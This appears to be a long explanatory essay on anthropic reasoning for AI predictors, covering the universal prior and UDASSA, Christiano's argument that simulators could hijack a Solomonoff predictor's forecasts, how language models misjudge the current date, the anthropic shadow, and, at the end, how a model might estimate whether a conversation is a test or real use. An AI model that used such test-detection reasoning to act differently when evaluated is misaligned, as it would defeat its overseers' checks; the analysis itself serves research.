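When training data can't settle a question, such as how many observers the universe contains, a predictor's answer depends partly on its prior. The universal prior is a mathematical ideal that favours short computer programs. Its answers to self-locating questions agree with SIA in some cases and with SSA in others, depending on how many bits it takes to locate an observer.

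### The universal prior

Ray Solomonoff introduced this prior in 1964. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. If a coin toss decides each bit of its program, a particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L). This probability is the program's weight, so a program ten bits shorter than another has about a thousand times the weight. The prior probability of some data is the total weight of all the programs that print it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who has seen 0101 and wants to predict the next bit. They compare the total weight of the programs that print 01010 with the total for 01011.

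No computer can do this exactly, because no general method can tell which programs will eventually print something and which will run forever. The prior is still useful as a standard for judging practical methods. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that if a deterministic program generates the data, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program.

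### Why a theory of the world needs a locator

A predictor has to forecast its own data, which are a tiny part of the world. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, shows why a theory of the whole world is not enough to do this. A very short program can print the natural numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). The resulting string contains every finite pattern, including a complete record of our universe if such a record is finite. But we can't use the program to predict anything until we specify where in the string our record begins, and that position takes about as many bits to write down as the record itself.

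*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) describes Hutter's remedy, which is to minimise the length of the theory plus the length of the instructions for finding the observer. Astronomers who put the Sun at the centre of the solar system made its laws simpler, but they then had to specify which planet we are on. Picking one planet out of eight takes three bits.

A program that predicts a camera's signal in this way would contain the laws of physics, the initial state of the universe, and a locator, meaning instructions for finding the camera and turning its signal into bits. The locator may make up much of the program's length.

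### UDASSA and Sleeping Beauty

UDASSA is an anthropic rule based on the length of the locator. The name combines "universal distribution" with "absolute self-selection assumption". Wei Dai proposed the idea on a mailing list in the late 1990s but has since rejected it. Hal Finney and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano later argued for it.

Suppose a world w takes L(w) bits to describe, and finding observer i in it takes another l(i) bits. The weight of being that observer is

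2^(−L(w)) · 2^(−l(i)).

Adding this up over everyone in w who shares your evidence gives the weight of w. The first factor plays the same role as the prior P(w) in the earlier formulas. SIA multiplies P(w) by the number of observers, whereas UDASSA multiplies it by a sum in which observers who are harder to locate count for less.

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, programs for the heads and tails worlds should be about equally long. A locator must specify a place and a time in the universe, which may take hundreds of bits, but Monday and Tuesday should take about the same number, k. The heads world then has one awakening of weight 2^(−k) and the tails world has two, so Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/3. If she learns that it is Monday, one awakening remains in each world and her probability for heads becomes 1/2, as under SIA.

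These answers depend on how the locator works. The table compares three ways of coding the last step, picking out the day.

| Code for the day | Weight of heads | Weight of tails | Heads on waking | Heads on "Monday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit: 0 for Monday, 1 for Tuesday | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Variable length: 1 for Monday, 010 for Tuesday | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/8 | 4/9 | 1/2 |
| A choice among the awakenings that occur | 1 | 1/2 + 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

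The first code gives SIA's answers. The third code needs one bit after tails and none after heads, because heads leaves only one awakening to choose. It gives the answers of SSA with Beauty's awakenings as the reference class. Carlsmith, who has examined UDASSA at length, makes both points. He gets 1/3 for a similar case with people in rooms labelled 0 and 1, and notes that a locator that samples at random from a reference class would probably make Beauty a halfer.

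### What happens with very many observers

UDASSA differs most from SIA when there are many observers. N observers need N different addresses, and a typical address has to be about log2 N bits long. Each observer then has a weight of about 1/N, so their total weight stays near 1 however large N is.

In the Presumptuous Philosopher case, the smaller cosmos has a trillion trillion observers, or about 2^80, and the larger has about 2^120. The totals are

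2^80 · 2^(−80) = 1 and 2^120 · 2^(−120) = 1,

so the trillion-to-one advantage that SIA gives the larger cosmos disappears.

The same reasoning does not make Beauty a halfer, even though two awakenings need longer addresses than one. A program can use a shorter address only if it also specifies the address's length. Having one awakening instead of two would save at most one bit, and the extra instruction would cancel that. Between the two cosmologies, the saving is 40 bits, while specifying the address's length takes only about a dozen bits on either theory.

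The variable-length code in the table shows how the limit arises. It writes each number in binary and puts zeros in front to show how many digits the number has, so 3 is 011 and 4 is 00100. The first observer has a weight of 1/2, the first three have a total of 3/4, and the first thousand have a total of 0.999. Even in an infinite population, the weights add up to only 1. SIA has trouble with an infinite population because nobody can spread credence equally over infinitely many people.

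UDASSA need not produce the Doomsday argument either. If a locator counts people from the beginning, finding person number 60 billion takes about 36 bits plus a small overhead, whether 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live. The Doomsday argument's shift toward a smaller population returns only if the locator chooses from the complete population, which takes about 38 bits for 200 billion people and 48 for 200 trillion. That ten-bit difference favors the smaller population by the usual factor of about a thousand.

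This protection against presumptuousness can fail when two theories posit a cosmos of the same size, but the second has a thousand times as many observers. If the locator uses coordinates in space and time, each observer's address is equally long on both theories, so the second theory's weight rises a thousandfold, as it would under SIA. UDASSA with such a locator weakens the philosopher's argument only when more observers means a larger cosmos.

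### Carlsmith's objections

Carlsmith accepts that these limits are attractive but thinks it is a serious drawback that UDASSA treats people in the same situation differently because one of them is easier to describe. His example has a million identical men in numbered white rooms. He uses a machine that reads three symbols (0, 1 and a stop mark), so each extra digit divides the weight by three. The man in room 1 is then 27 times as likely to be "you" as the man in room 10, whose number in binary (1010) is three digits longer.

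This looks worse when you bet on it. Suppose you will wake once in room 1 and once in room 2, without remembering the other awakening, and each time you are offered a bet that wins $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2. On Carlsmith's machine you should be 75% sure that you are in room 1, so the bet has an expected value of $5 and you accept it. But you accept it at both awakenings, so you always lose a total of $40.

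Some supporters of UDASSA reply that its weights measure how much they care about each observer. This resembles Armstrong's treatment of Beauty's coupon, but it replaces an odd belief with the odd ethical view that a man matters 27 times as much because his door has a shorter number. A less extreme locator would treat the rooms more equally, but it would also behave more like SIA, so some of the presumptuousness would return.

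Nobody knows which locator is shortest, and Carlsmith considers this a serious problem in its own right. He imagines a coin toss that creates ten people after heads and ninety after tails. Their doors have prime numbers on them, their hats differ in size, and pigeons sit on some of the hats. SIA gives heads a probability of 1/10 and SSA gives 1/2. UDASSA gives no answer until someone works out whether the shortest program finds people by primes, hats, pigeons or something else. We could guess that all ten people are about equally easy to find, but the answer would then depend on that guess.

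Christiano's best-known example has the same weakness. He argues that splitting a computer with wires two atoms thick into two computers with wires one atom thick has no moral significance, because the number of short descriptions that lead to the simulated mind stays the same. This holds if the locator picks out atoms, but a locator that picks out computers would give a different answer.

The length of every program also depends on the choice of universal machine. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates this with an invented version of Python in which programmers must type each letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to call the command that runs ordinary Python code, which adds a fixed length of about forty characters. In general, switching machines changes the shortest program's length by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions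 of Optimality* calls the choice of machine an open question with no answer in sight.

In ordinary forecasting, the constant matters less as evidence accumulates. It matters much more for self-location, because if two observers have exactly the same evidence, nothing they see can correct a bad starting ratio between them. A machine that shortens one observer's locator by 20 bits makes that observer about a million times as likely. I think this is the deepest of the objections, because it applies even if someone finds the shortest locator.

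### Dropping the location step

UDASSA's calculations also assume that the shortest program divides neatly into a world and a locator. Carlsmith doubts this, because a program might save bits by using the same string twice, once as the laws of physics and once as a set of coordinates.

Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, avoids the assumption by starting from an observer's present state instead of asking where the observer is. The theory uses ideas from algorithmic information theory, which studies program length, to work out what the observer should expect to experience next. An external world appears only as an approximate description of the resulting regularities. The theory implies that an observer should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many exist, and that switching off a simulation does not, in general, end the experience of those inside it.

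Müller's main motivation for his theory is that the facts of the world don't answer some questions. A dying patient whose brain will be simulated on a computer may want to know whether they will wake up in the simulation. The simulated person will say yes whether or not that happens, so no outside observer can check. For the same reason, no outside observer can test the theory's most striking predictions. The theory removes the problem of choosing a locator, but program lengths still depend on the choice of machine.

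### Christiano's simulated inputs

In 2016 Christiano argued that the universal prior could lead a predictor to treat its data as the product of a simulation. His argument has roughly six premises.

1. A predictor uses the universal prior to forecast a data stream, such as a camera's signal, and people base important decisions on the forecasts.
2. The direct explanation of the stream is long, because it has to describe our world and then find the camera.
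3. Some very short programs run universes in which intelligent life evolves and eventually controls much of its surroundings.
4. The inhabitants could discover that their physics is simple, and work out which parts of their universe a short locator would read.
5. Some of them would want influence elsewhere. They could simulate other universes, find important predictors, and write copies of those predictors' inputs in the places a short locator would read.
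6. A program that runs their universe and reads those places would reproduce the camera's data. If it is shorter than the direct explanation, it dominates the forecasts, and the simulators can insert a false one when it suits them.

Let W and C be the bits needed for our world and the camera. Let S be the bits for the simulators' universe, R for the rule that reads their message, and D for their choice of this stream as a target. The simulators' program has more weight if

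S + R + D < W + C.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* tries to estimate some of these numbers. Programmers have written Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules, in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. With a starting pattern and a reading rule, the post's total is about 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000. The simulators also save bits by ignoring most targets. If they care only about predictors whose machine makes their own universe easy to describe, the post guesses that they save 20 to 30 bits, a factor of a million to a billion. Ignoring unimportant decisions saves about 10 more bits.

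Bostrom has suggested a related idea, in which an AI concludes that it may be in a simulation and tries to please whoever is running it. The AI can reach this conclusion by ordinary reasoning about how many simulations exist, without a universal prior. Carlsmith points out a weakness in this counting argument. A human who wakes in a room and reads that its builder made nine simulated squid-people and one unsimulated human should be sure of being the unsimulated human, however many squid-people there are. Simulations of our era would likewise differ from it in details such as the books on a particular shelf. Christiano's simulators avoid this objection because they copy the predictor's inputs exactly.

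### How many bits do the simulators save?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that a system trained to imitate people is unlikely to cause human extinction. In reply to Christiano, they say that the camera's location is as hard for the simulators to specify as for anyone else. The simulators have to pick our world from all the worlds they might target, and then the right stream within it, so D includes most of C.

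That leaves the saving from targeting only important streams. Cohen and Hutter argue that a program could make the same saving without simulators, by sampling directly from important and exploitable worlds. They consider this direct version much simpler, because the simulators' program has to produce the same distribution and also needs a universe whose inhabitants decide to sample from it. They add that if the simulators' version were simpler, we should believe that a program like it had produced our own lifetime of observations. A committed supporter of the universal prior might accept that conclusion, so this objection is weaker than the comparison of program lengths.

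Cohen's earlier post, *Response to What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?*, led to a long exchange with Christiano about premise 4. Cohen argued that nothing inside a simulated universe reveals the rule the machine uses to turn that universe into output. In a small example with 80 output instructions and three options for each, the inhabitants face 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, which intelligence can't reduce. Christiano answered that they don't need to know the rule. They can write their message in many places at once, such as the highest-energy events in the universe or star-sized clumps of matter. A rule that reads one of these may be much shorter than a rule that reads a particular hard drive on a moving planet.

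Cohen later offered figures for each step, with wide ranges around them.

| Step | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent life emerges | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet begun its output | 18 | 10–30 |
| The inhabitants guess the output rule well | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy important streams | 15 | 8–35 |
| They later insert a false prediction | 5 | 1–12 |
| Direct program, without simulators | 30 | 18–100 |

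The simulators' steps add up to 96 bits, so on these guesses the direct program has 2^66 times the weight. But the lowest figures for the five steps add up to 47 bits, well below the highest figure for the direct program. Christiano objected that the comparison should use a program that searches many worlds for any pattern intelligent life could engineer, and Cohen agreed that this would save a significant number of bits. Neither can calculate the programs' lengths, which also depend on the machine. Cohen and Hutter have shown that the simulators' advantage is smaller than C alone suggests, but which program is shorter remains a matter of judgement.

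The simulators may also decide that the project isn't worth the resources. The universal prior ignores running time, but anyone who simulates whole civilisations has to supply the computation. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* replies that the same computation could give the simulators influence over many universes. That is possible, but it adds another assumption about what they want.

### What should "optimal prediction" mean?

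Lukas Finnveden distinguishes two definitions of optimal prediction after seeing some data. Under the first, a system should give each continuation the probability with which it follows those data across all possible universes, including simulations, so simulators who copy the data affect the correct answer. Under the second, the system should predict what happens next in the world where its developers will use it. If that world is not a simulation, a system that expects simulators to intervene is making a mistake.

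Finnveden prefers the second definition, under which Christiano's problem is one of inner alignment. This means that training may produce a system that does badly in use despite a good objective. Under the first definition, the problem would be one of outer alignment, meaning that the objective itself is at fault.

A critic replied that nobody can be sure our world isn't a simulation, so the definition seems to build in an assumption that may be false. Finnveden answered that a predictor with unlimited data of the right kind would eventually detect any simulators who intervene, and that only those simulators matter. He also noted that a system trained to imitate him would still express some belief in being simulated, because he holds that belief. Real training data are finite, so training may not produce the behavior his definition prescribes.

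Training is closer to the second definition, because copies of the training examples in other universes add nothing to the loss. These copies can influence the predictor only through its prior.

### Predictors that are part of what they predict

Traditionally, the universal prior assumes a predictor outside the world it predicts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper from Google, places the predictor inside that world. Its agent considers hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent, and predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Since each hypothesis has to generate this agent's history, it already includes the information needed to locate the agent.

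The agent's hypotheses must include the true universe, which is mathematically difficult because that universe may contain other agents that are predicting the agent. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with reflective oracles, idealised devices that can answer questions about programs that consult the same device, and prove that the agents can then predict one another consistently.

They also prove that a prior favouring short programs always makes an agent's policy informative about its surroundings. If a player's program is 1,000 bits long, describing two unrelated players takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies of one player takes 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to copy it. The prior therefore gives vastly more weight to a universe with two copies. As a result, the agent treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do, as evidential decision theory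 recommends, and can cooperate with its twin in a prisoner's dilemma.

If such an agent also located itself as UDASSA does in the Sleeping Beauty problem, it would assign heads a credence of 1/3 and reason evidentially, so it would pay up to 80p for Armstrong's coupon. The theorems concern ideal agents that no computer can run exactly, and it is still a conjecture that language models behave like them.

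### Do trained networks have this prior?

Neural networks favour simple functions in several measurable senses. If researchers choose a network's parameters at random, some functions turn up far more often than others. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes evidence that a function's probability falls roughly exponentially with the length of its description, the same form as 2^(−L). Training often adds to the effect. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports that larger networks often show the bias, and that deep transformers (the type of network behind most language models) usually learn simple interactions between inputs before complicated ones.

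Some of the closest evidence for a preference for short programs comes from a 2023 study reviewed in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026). It found that transformers learn the shortest program that fits their training data in RASP, a small language designed to describe what transformers compute. Here the network's design takes the place of the arbitrary universal machine. Developers can change that design, and *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) found that the bias depends heavily on activation functions, the simple formulas that a network applies between its layers. However, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) cites work that found no such bias, and proposes adding a preference for short descriptions to the training objective.

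The functions that are simple for a transformer can also differ sharply from those with short programs. A very short program can compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of ones, so the universal prior gives parity a high weight. But changing any single bit changes the answer, and transformers have trouble learning functions that are so sensitive to their inputs. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes a related result from the same year, in which researchers used the transformer's strong simplicity bias to construct noisy data sets that it failed to learn.

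The universal prior also ignores running time, so it gives full weight to a short program that simulates a universe for billions of years. A transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token and can't run Christiano's simulators, although a model that reasons in words could still consider that they might exist. The argument about simulated inputs therefore doesn't carry over directly to trained networks.

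These measurements concern functions of ordinary inputs and don't test whether a network gives more weight to observers who are easier to describe. Researchers could test this with small simulated worlds that contain identical observers, some at positions with short descriptions and others at positions with long ones. They could train a network to predict positions in some worlds, then test it on new worlds where the training data fit several rules equally well. If the network favoured the easily described positions there, and the preference changed with the network's design, that would be evidence of a locator-like prior. Scoring the network on every position would not reveal this prior, because with enough data the network would learn the actual frequencies whatever its prior.

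## What training text implies about the date and about catastrophes

Training data are plentiful but unrepresentative for some self-locating questions. All the text in a corpus was written before people use the language model trained on it, which can bias the model's predictions about the date. The writers also all lived in a civilisation that had so far survived, which may bias its predictions about catastrophes.

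### Why the record seems to stop early

People keep writing about a year long after it ends. Suppose they eventually write 100 pages about each year: 40 during the year itself, 30 in the next year, 20 in the year after that and 10 in the year after that. A corpus that ends in December 2025 then contains 100 pages about 2022, 90 about 2023, 70 about 2024 and only 40 about 2025, so it seems to end earlier than it does.

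Verb tense is misleading too. Suppose people write about a year in the present tense while it lasts and in the past tense afterwards. The corpus then has 40 present-tense pages about 2024 and only 30 in the past tense, so a predictor that learns from these counts treats 2024 as not yet over. It treats 2023 as over, because 50 pages about that year are in the past tense and 40 are in the present. Its estimate of the current date is therefore about a year too early.

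In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues tested 13 base models, which have learned only to continue text. They gave each model phrases such as "In 1960 there" and looked for the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" had a higher combined probability than "was" and "were". That year was earlier than the year of the data cutoff (the date of the newest training text) in eight models, the same in four and later in one. The average error was 0.85 years.

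The researchers traced this to the training text. The open model OLMo2 was trained first on a large web corpus and then on a smaller, curated one. Between the two stages, the year at which the model switched tense moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller version and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger. The researchers also counted which verbs followed these phrases in each corpus, and found the switch at 2020 in the first and 2024 in the second.

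An earlier paper, *Dated Data* (2024), used a different method. It compared how well a model predicts versions of the same documents from different dates, and took the date of the best-predicted version as the model's effective cutoff. This often differed drastically from the cutoff that developers reported, because new crawls of the web contain old pages and deduplication is imperfect. On the same 13 base models, the method's date is always too early, by 2.7 years on average. The method shows which version of the facts a model has learned best, so it is a poor guide to what the model treats as the present.

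### Asking for the year and the cutoff

Base models do much worse when someone asks for the year directly. With ten prompts, such as the opening of a story set in the current year, the two versions of OLMo2 gave average answers of 2011 and 2016, although their data ran to December 2023. They assigned a probability of only about 6% to the years they chose. By the standard of their training, this isn't much of a mistake, because the loss scores a base model on documents from the whole corpus. Its best answer is therefore a guess at when a typical document was written, not at when someone is using the model.

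Fine-tuning on example conversations changed the answer to 2023 on every prompt. The answer was 2021 when van Adrichem and colleagues removed all the conversations that contained years, and 2223 when they instead added 200 to every year mentioned. The years in the conversations thus largely determine the answer.

Agreement with the training cutoff is the wrong standard for a question about the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues describe 2023 as aligned with the cutoff, but the model's data ran to the end of that year, so nobody could have talked to the finished model before 2024.

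Models also tend to put their training cutoff too early. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 to look for the dates at which each model's accuracy dropped, and also recorded the cutoff each model reported for itself. Of the 23 models whose developers had published a cutoff, 17 gave an earlier date than the developer did and 6 gave the same date. The median gap was nine months.

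OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an extreme case. OpenAI gives the model's cutoff as July 2024, but its accuracy drops in September 2023 and its self-reported cutoff is September 2021. Thin coverage of recent months could explain the early drop in accuracy. Similarly, *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) found that the accuracy of every model it tested fell faster from about September 2021, and suggested that training corpora might contain more text from before then. But thin coverage is a poor explanation for a self-reported cutoff that is almost three years too early. The model may be repeating what people wrote about GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model whose cutoff was September 2021.

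Models can also give answers based on old text when they know newer facts. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested 16 models on Vietnam's administrative map, which the government redrew in 2025. When the prompt contained no date, 12 of the models gave only the old answer 89–100% of the time for units that the reform had absorbed into others. Many models used the new map if the question named the reform, so testing them only with plain questions would underestimate what they know. *ViAdminShift* suggests that the abundance of older text is one cause, but it did not measure the training data.

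Sometimes a model doesn't seem to assume any present date. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, an informal post on LessWrong, reports that GPT-4.1 answered "Yes" to the title question. The model also said that mammoths were still alive in December. A person would take "December" to mean the most recent one, but the model seems to accept any past December.

### Weighting each possible "now" by its conversations

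A better estimate of the current date is the cutoff plus the delay before release and the average time between release and use. If developers release a model six months after its cutoff and people use it evenly for a year, conversations take place 6 to 18 months after the cutoff, or 12 months on average. The average is 10 months if use instead declines steadily to zero over that year, and 14 if it grows steadily from zero.

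The delay before release varies a lot. It was four months for Claude Sonnet 4 and 13 for gpt-oss-120b, according to the dates that Pęzik and colleagues collected. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), two months after the end of its reliable knowledge. If its use were spread evenly over the following year, its average conversation would take place around 1 March 2027. Two thirds of its conversations would be in 2027, so it would usually be wrong if it answered "2026" because its data end in 2026.

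If a model estimates the current date by counting forward from its self-reported cutoff, a cutoff that is too early makes the error larger. Grok-4's self-reported cutoff was in late 2023, but its developer, xAI, gives November 2024, and Pęzik and colleagues list its release as August 2025. If its use were spread evenly over the year after release, the average conversation would be in February 2026, more than two years after the self-reported cutoff.

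When the dates of use are known, SSA, SIA and double halfing all support weighting each date by its number of conversations. When the model's length of service is uncertain, SIA can give a different result from the other two. Suppose the model is released six months after its training cutoff and stays in service for either 6 or 24 months, with equal probability and the same number of conversations each month. The longer service contains four times as many conversations, so under SIA its probability is 80%, and the expected current date is 16.2 months after the cutoff. Under double halfing, and under SSA with the model's own conversations as the reference class, the probability stays at 50% and the expected date is 13.5 months after the cutoff.

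*The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025) illustrates this problem with a bus stop where the gaps between buses are 8 or 16 minutes and equally common. A passenger who arrives at a random moment is twice as likely to arrive in a long gap, so the average wait is 6 minutes 40 seconds, rather than the 6 minutes that equal weighting would give. Burock accepts the extra weight on long gaps when gaps of both kinds exist, but not when only one of two possibilities is real. On this view, a model that knows only that it is one of many, some with short lives and some with long ones, should give extra weight to a long life. If there is only one model and its time in service is uncertain, Burock would leave the probabilities equal, whereas a defender of SIA would still favour the longer service.

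### What developers tell models to assume

Developers can avoid most of this guesswork by giving the model the date. Anthropic, which makes Claude, does this in its own apps through a system prompt, a text that the model reads before the user's first message in every conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that updates to these prompts don't apply to the interface that other developers' programs use, so those developers may have to supply the date themselves.

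The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the end of May 2026 as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge. It separately gives the current date, which the app fills in, and instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would if talking to someone from that date. Anthropic uses the same instruction for Fable 5.1, with the end of June as the cutoff.

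Such prompts sometimes have to supply facts that the training data already cover. The programmer Simon Willison notes that Claude 4.6's prompt included the fact that Donald Trump was president and had taken office in January 2025, because the model would otherwise deny it. Yet Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* says that the 4.6 models were trained on data up to August 2025, seven months after the inauguration. Anthropic dropped the statement in version 4.7, which was trained on data up to January 2026.

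A model can repeat the date in its prompt without writing as if that were the current date. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of OLMo2 on conversations with a year in the system prompt, then tested it with 351 different years. It repeated the stated year 94.6% of the time, but its tense matched that year only 1.7% of the time. When told that the year was 1988, it gave 1988 as the year but still wrote about 2021 in the past tense. Among the larger models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B always repeated the stated year and matched the tense to it 53% of the time. The other larger models all matched it less than 40% of the time.

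Changing the model itself has so far worked no better. Van Adrichem and colleagues edited parameters to change either the stated year or the tense, but edits aimed at one left the other almost unchanged. Earlier, *Set the Clock* (2024) tried to align all of a model's factual answers to one chosen year by tuning Llama 2 to answer as of 2021 or 2022.

Including a date in the prompt can change which facts a model recalls, at least in some recent models. On the Vietnamese questions, Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer gave only the old answer 6–70% of the time without a date, and 0–38% of the time when the system prompt included a date after the reform.

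### Missing records and missing observers

These errors about the date come from an ordinary skew in the data, which a developer can reduce by waiting, since many of the missing pages about 2025 will exist by 2028. Survivorship bias can often be corrected too. Books about successful companies leave out the bankrupt ones, but a researcher can still look up the bankruptcies. *Are LLMs Prescient?* acknowledges a similar gap, because it takes its forecasting questions from news articles, which report events that happened and omit possible events that didn't. Writing the questions in advance could fill that gap.

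An observer-selection effect is harder to correct, because nobody could have collected the missing records. If an asteroid had killed all our ancestors, no library would contain an account of it. Burock argues that observers play no special part in the mathematics. A biologist who spots a single wolf has to make the same kind of correction when estimating the size of packs, because a large pack has more wolves to spot. That seems right about the formulas, but the biologist can also go and count the packs, whereas no historian can visit the planets where everyone died.

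### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that an observation selection effect distorts estimates of the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. Scientists base these estimates on how often such events have happened, but observers can find only events that did not prevent them from existing. The observed frequency of the worst catastrophes is therefore systematically too low.

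Suppose there are 1,000 planets with life, and in each of ten long periods a planet has a 20% chance of a catastrophe. Nine in ten catastrophes end life for good, and life recovers from the rest. In each period, a planet with life avoids catastrophe with probability 0.80, recovers from one with probability 0.02 and loses all life with probability 0.18. After ten periods, life remains on about 137 planets. Historians there would find records of a catastrophe in 0.02/0.82 of the periods on average, or one in 41, although the true rate is one in five. If they trusted the records, they would underestimate the danger by a factor of 8.2.

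*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) defines an "anthropic overconfidence parameter" for errors of this kind. It also describes a case in which selection could have the opposite effect. The impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs may have had to fall within a narrow range of sizes for humans to evolve. If so, every human record will contain such an impact, however rare these impacts are, and will overstate their frequency.

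The argument is simplest for events that would leave no survivors. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* considers disasters that could destroy the planet or even the observable universe. Life on Earth has survived for nearly four billion years, but this doesn't by itself show that such disasters are rare, because all observers will find that their own species has survived so far. The paper therefore looks for an upper limit on how often these disasters happen that avoids this selection effect.

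### Does the shadow justify higher estimates?

The EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* page lists two critiques of the correction, Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) and Teruji Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Thomas argues that the shadow gives us no general reason to raise our estimates of risk. The example of the 1,000 planets assumes we already know how dangerous the universe is, so it doesn't refute him. To estimate the danger, we have to compare dangerous universes with safe ones.

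Suppose the chance of a catastrophe per period is either 20% (the dangerous hypothesis) or 2% (the safe one), and the two hypotheses are equally likely beforehand. As before, nine catastrophes in ten are fatal. Our own record is ten periods without a catastrophe. A planet has such a record with probability 0.8^10, or 10.7%, under the dangerous hypothesis and 0.98^10, or 81.7%, under the safe one. Someone who had never heard of the anthropic shadow would conclude from these two numbers that the dangerous hypothesis has a probability of 11.6%. The next table shows the probability of the dangerous hypothesis under each of the three rules from earlier sections, with all the historians in the universe as SSA's reference class.

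| Rule | Danger, if there is one planet | Danger, if there are 1,000 planets |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| SSA | 11.6% | 44% |
| Double halfing | 11.6% | 50% |

If there is only one planet, all three rules agree with the simple comparison. Our survival is then evidence that the universe is safe, because a dangerous one would probably have left nobody to ask the question.

If there are 1,000 planets, historians will almost certainly exist somewhere on either hypothesis. Under SIA, we still compare the expected numbers of planets with a record like ours, 107 and 817. Under SSA, we divide each by the number of planets with any historians, 137 and 834. Most surviving planets have a clean record in both universes, so finding one is only weak evidence under SSA. Under double halfing, it is no evidence, because both universes contain at least one planet with our record.

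Someone who uses SSA or double halfing and believes in many inhabited planets therefore has a reason to correct for the shadow. Bostrom, who defended SSA in *Anthropic Bias*, would have this reason if he believed in many such planets. Someone who uses SIA has no reason to make the correction, and neither does anyone who thinks that observers could have arisen only on Earth. Even under SSA, the clean record lowers the probability of the dangerous hypothesis from its initial 50%, though by much less than the simple comparison would. This supports Thomas's conclusion that there is no general reason for higher estimates, but higher estimates could still be justified under particular assumptions, which some people will accept.

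### Forecasting from recorded frequencies

If a language model were trained on the historians' records, its training text would contain one catastrophe in every 41 periods. On Thomas's view, the model has no general anthropic reason to use a different rate, and under SIA one in 41 fits such a record best. On the shadow view, a model given the information that nine in ten such catastrophes leave no historians should raise its forecast to one in five. It should not adjust its forecasts of recessions or ordinary earthquakes, because plenty of people survive to write about them.

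Neither view justifies giving an event zero probability just because it has never happened. A history without human extinction is compatible with a small annual risk of it, and ordinary statistics can account for this without an anthropic assumption.

Scoring forecasts against events creates a separate problem, because a forecast of human extinction can only be scored if humanity survives. Suppose extinction has a 2% chance of happening next year. If humanity survives, a model that predicted a 2% risk has a loss of 0.02 (−ln 0.98), while a model that predicted no risk has a loss of zero. Training therefore pushes the forecast towards zero whatever the true risk, and more data of the same kind would push it further. Developers could leave such questions out of the scoring, but the model's answers would then depend on how it generalises from disasters that people survived.

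No published experiment seems to have tested whether language models' forecasts of catastrophe fit either view. The closest is a test of standard survivorship bias in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). The test describes a pool of good and bad candidates and a characteristic that is almost equally common in both groups, then asks the model how important the characteristic is for telling them apart. The bias score is how much more important the model rates the characteristic in the test version of the question than in a control version. The bad candidates still exist and someone could examine them, so the test doesn't cover catastrophes that leave no observers.

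Researchers could test for the shadow directly by giving a model the two hypotheses and the clean record from the example in the table, and changing only the number of planets. The model's answers would fit SIA if its probability for the dangerous universe stayed near 12%, and SSA if that probability rose from 12% to about 44%.

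## How models judge whether they are in a test or in real use

Language models have difficulty judging whether a conversation is a test because many tests imitate ordinary requests, so a model may receive the same words in a test as in real use. Even with information about how many tests its developer runs and what they contain, a model could still be unable to tell whether it is in one. Kovarik and colleagues argue that if developers routinely simulate an agent and it can't distinguish the simulations from real use, it is justified in being uncertain which it is in.

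The right credence is the share of tests among all the cases with this context. Let T be the number of tests in which the model receives exactly this context, and R the number of real uses in which it does. The credence that this is a test should be

T / (T + R).

If the model knows both numbers, SSA, SIA and double halfing all give this answer, because each divides credence equally among the places in a world that have the same evidence.

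### Base rates, cues and replays

For a long and unusual context, a model has to estimate the ratio of T to R from the overall share of tests and from cues that are more common in tests than in real use.

Suppose a model has a million conversations, of which 1,000 are tests. Some cue, such as an exam-style question, appears in 80% of tests and 10% of real conversations. The cue then appears in 800 tests and 99,900 real conversations, so a model that sees it should put the probability of a test at 800/100,700, or about 0.8%. The cue makes the odds of a test eight times higher, but they started at 1 to 999. One conversation in nine would have to be a test for the cue to make a test as likely as real use.

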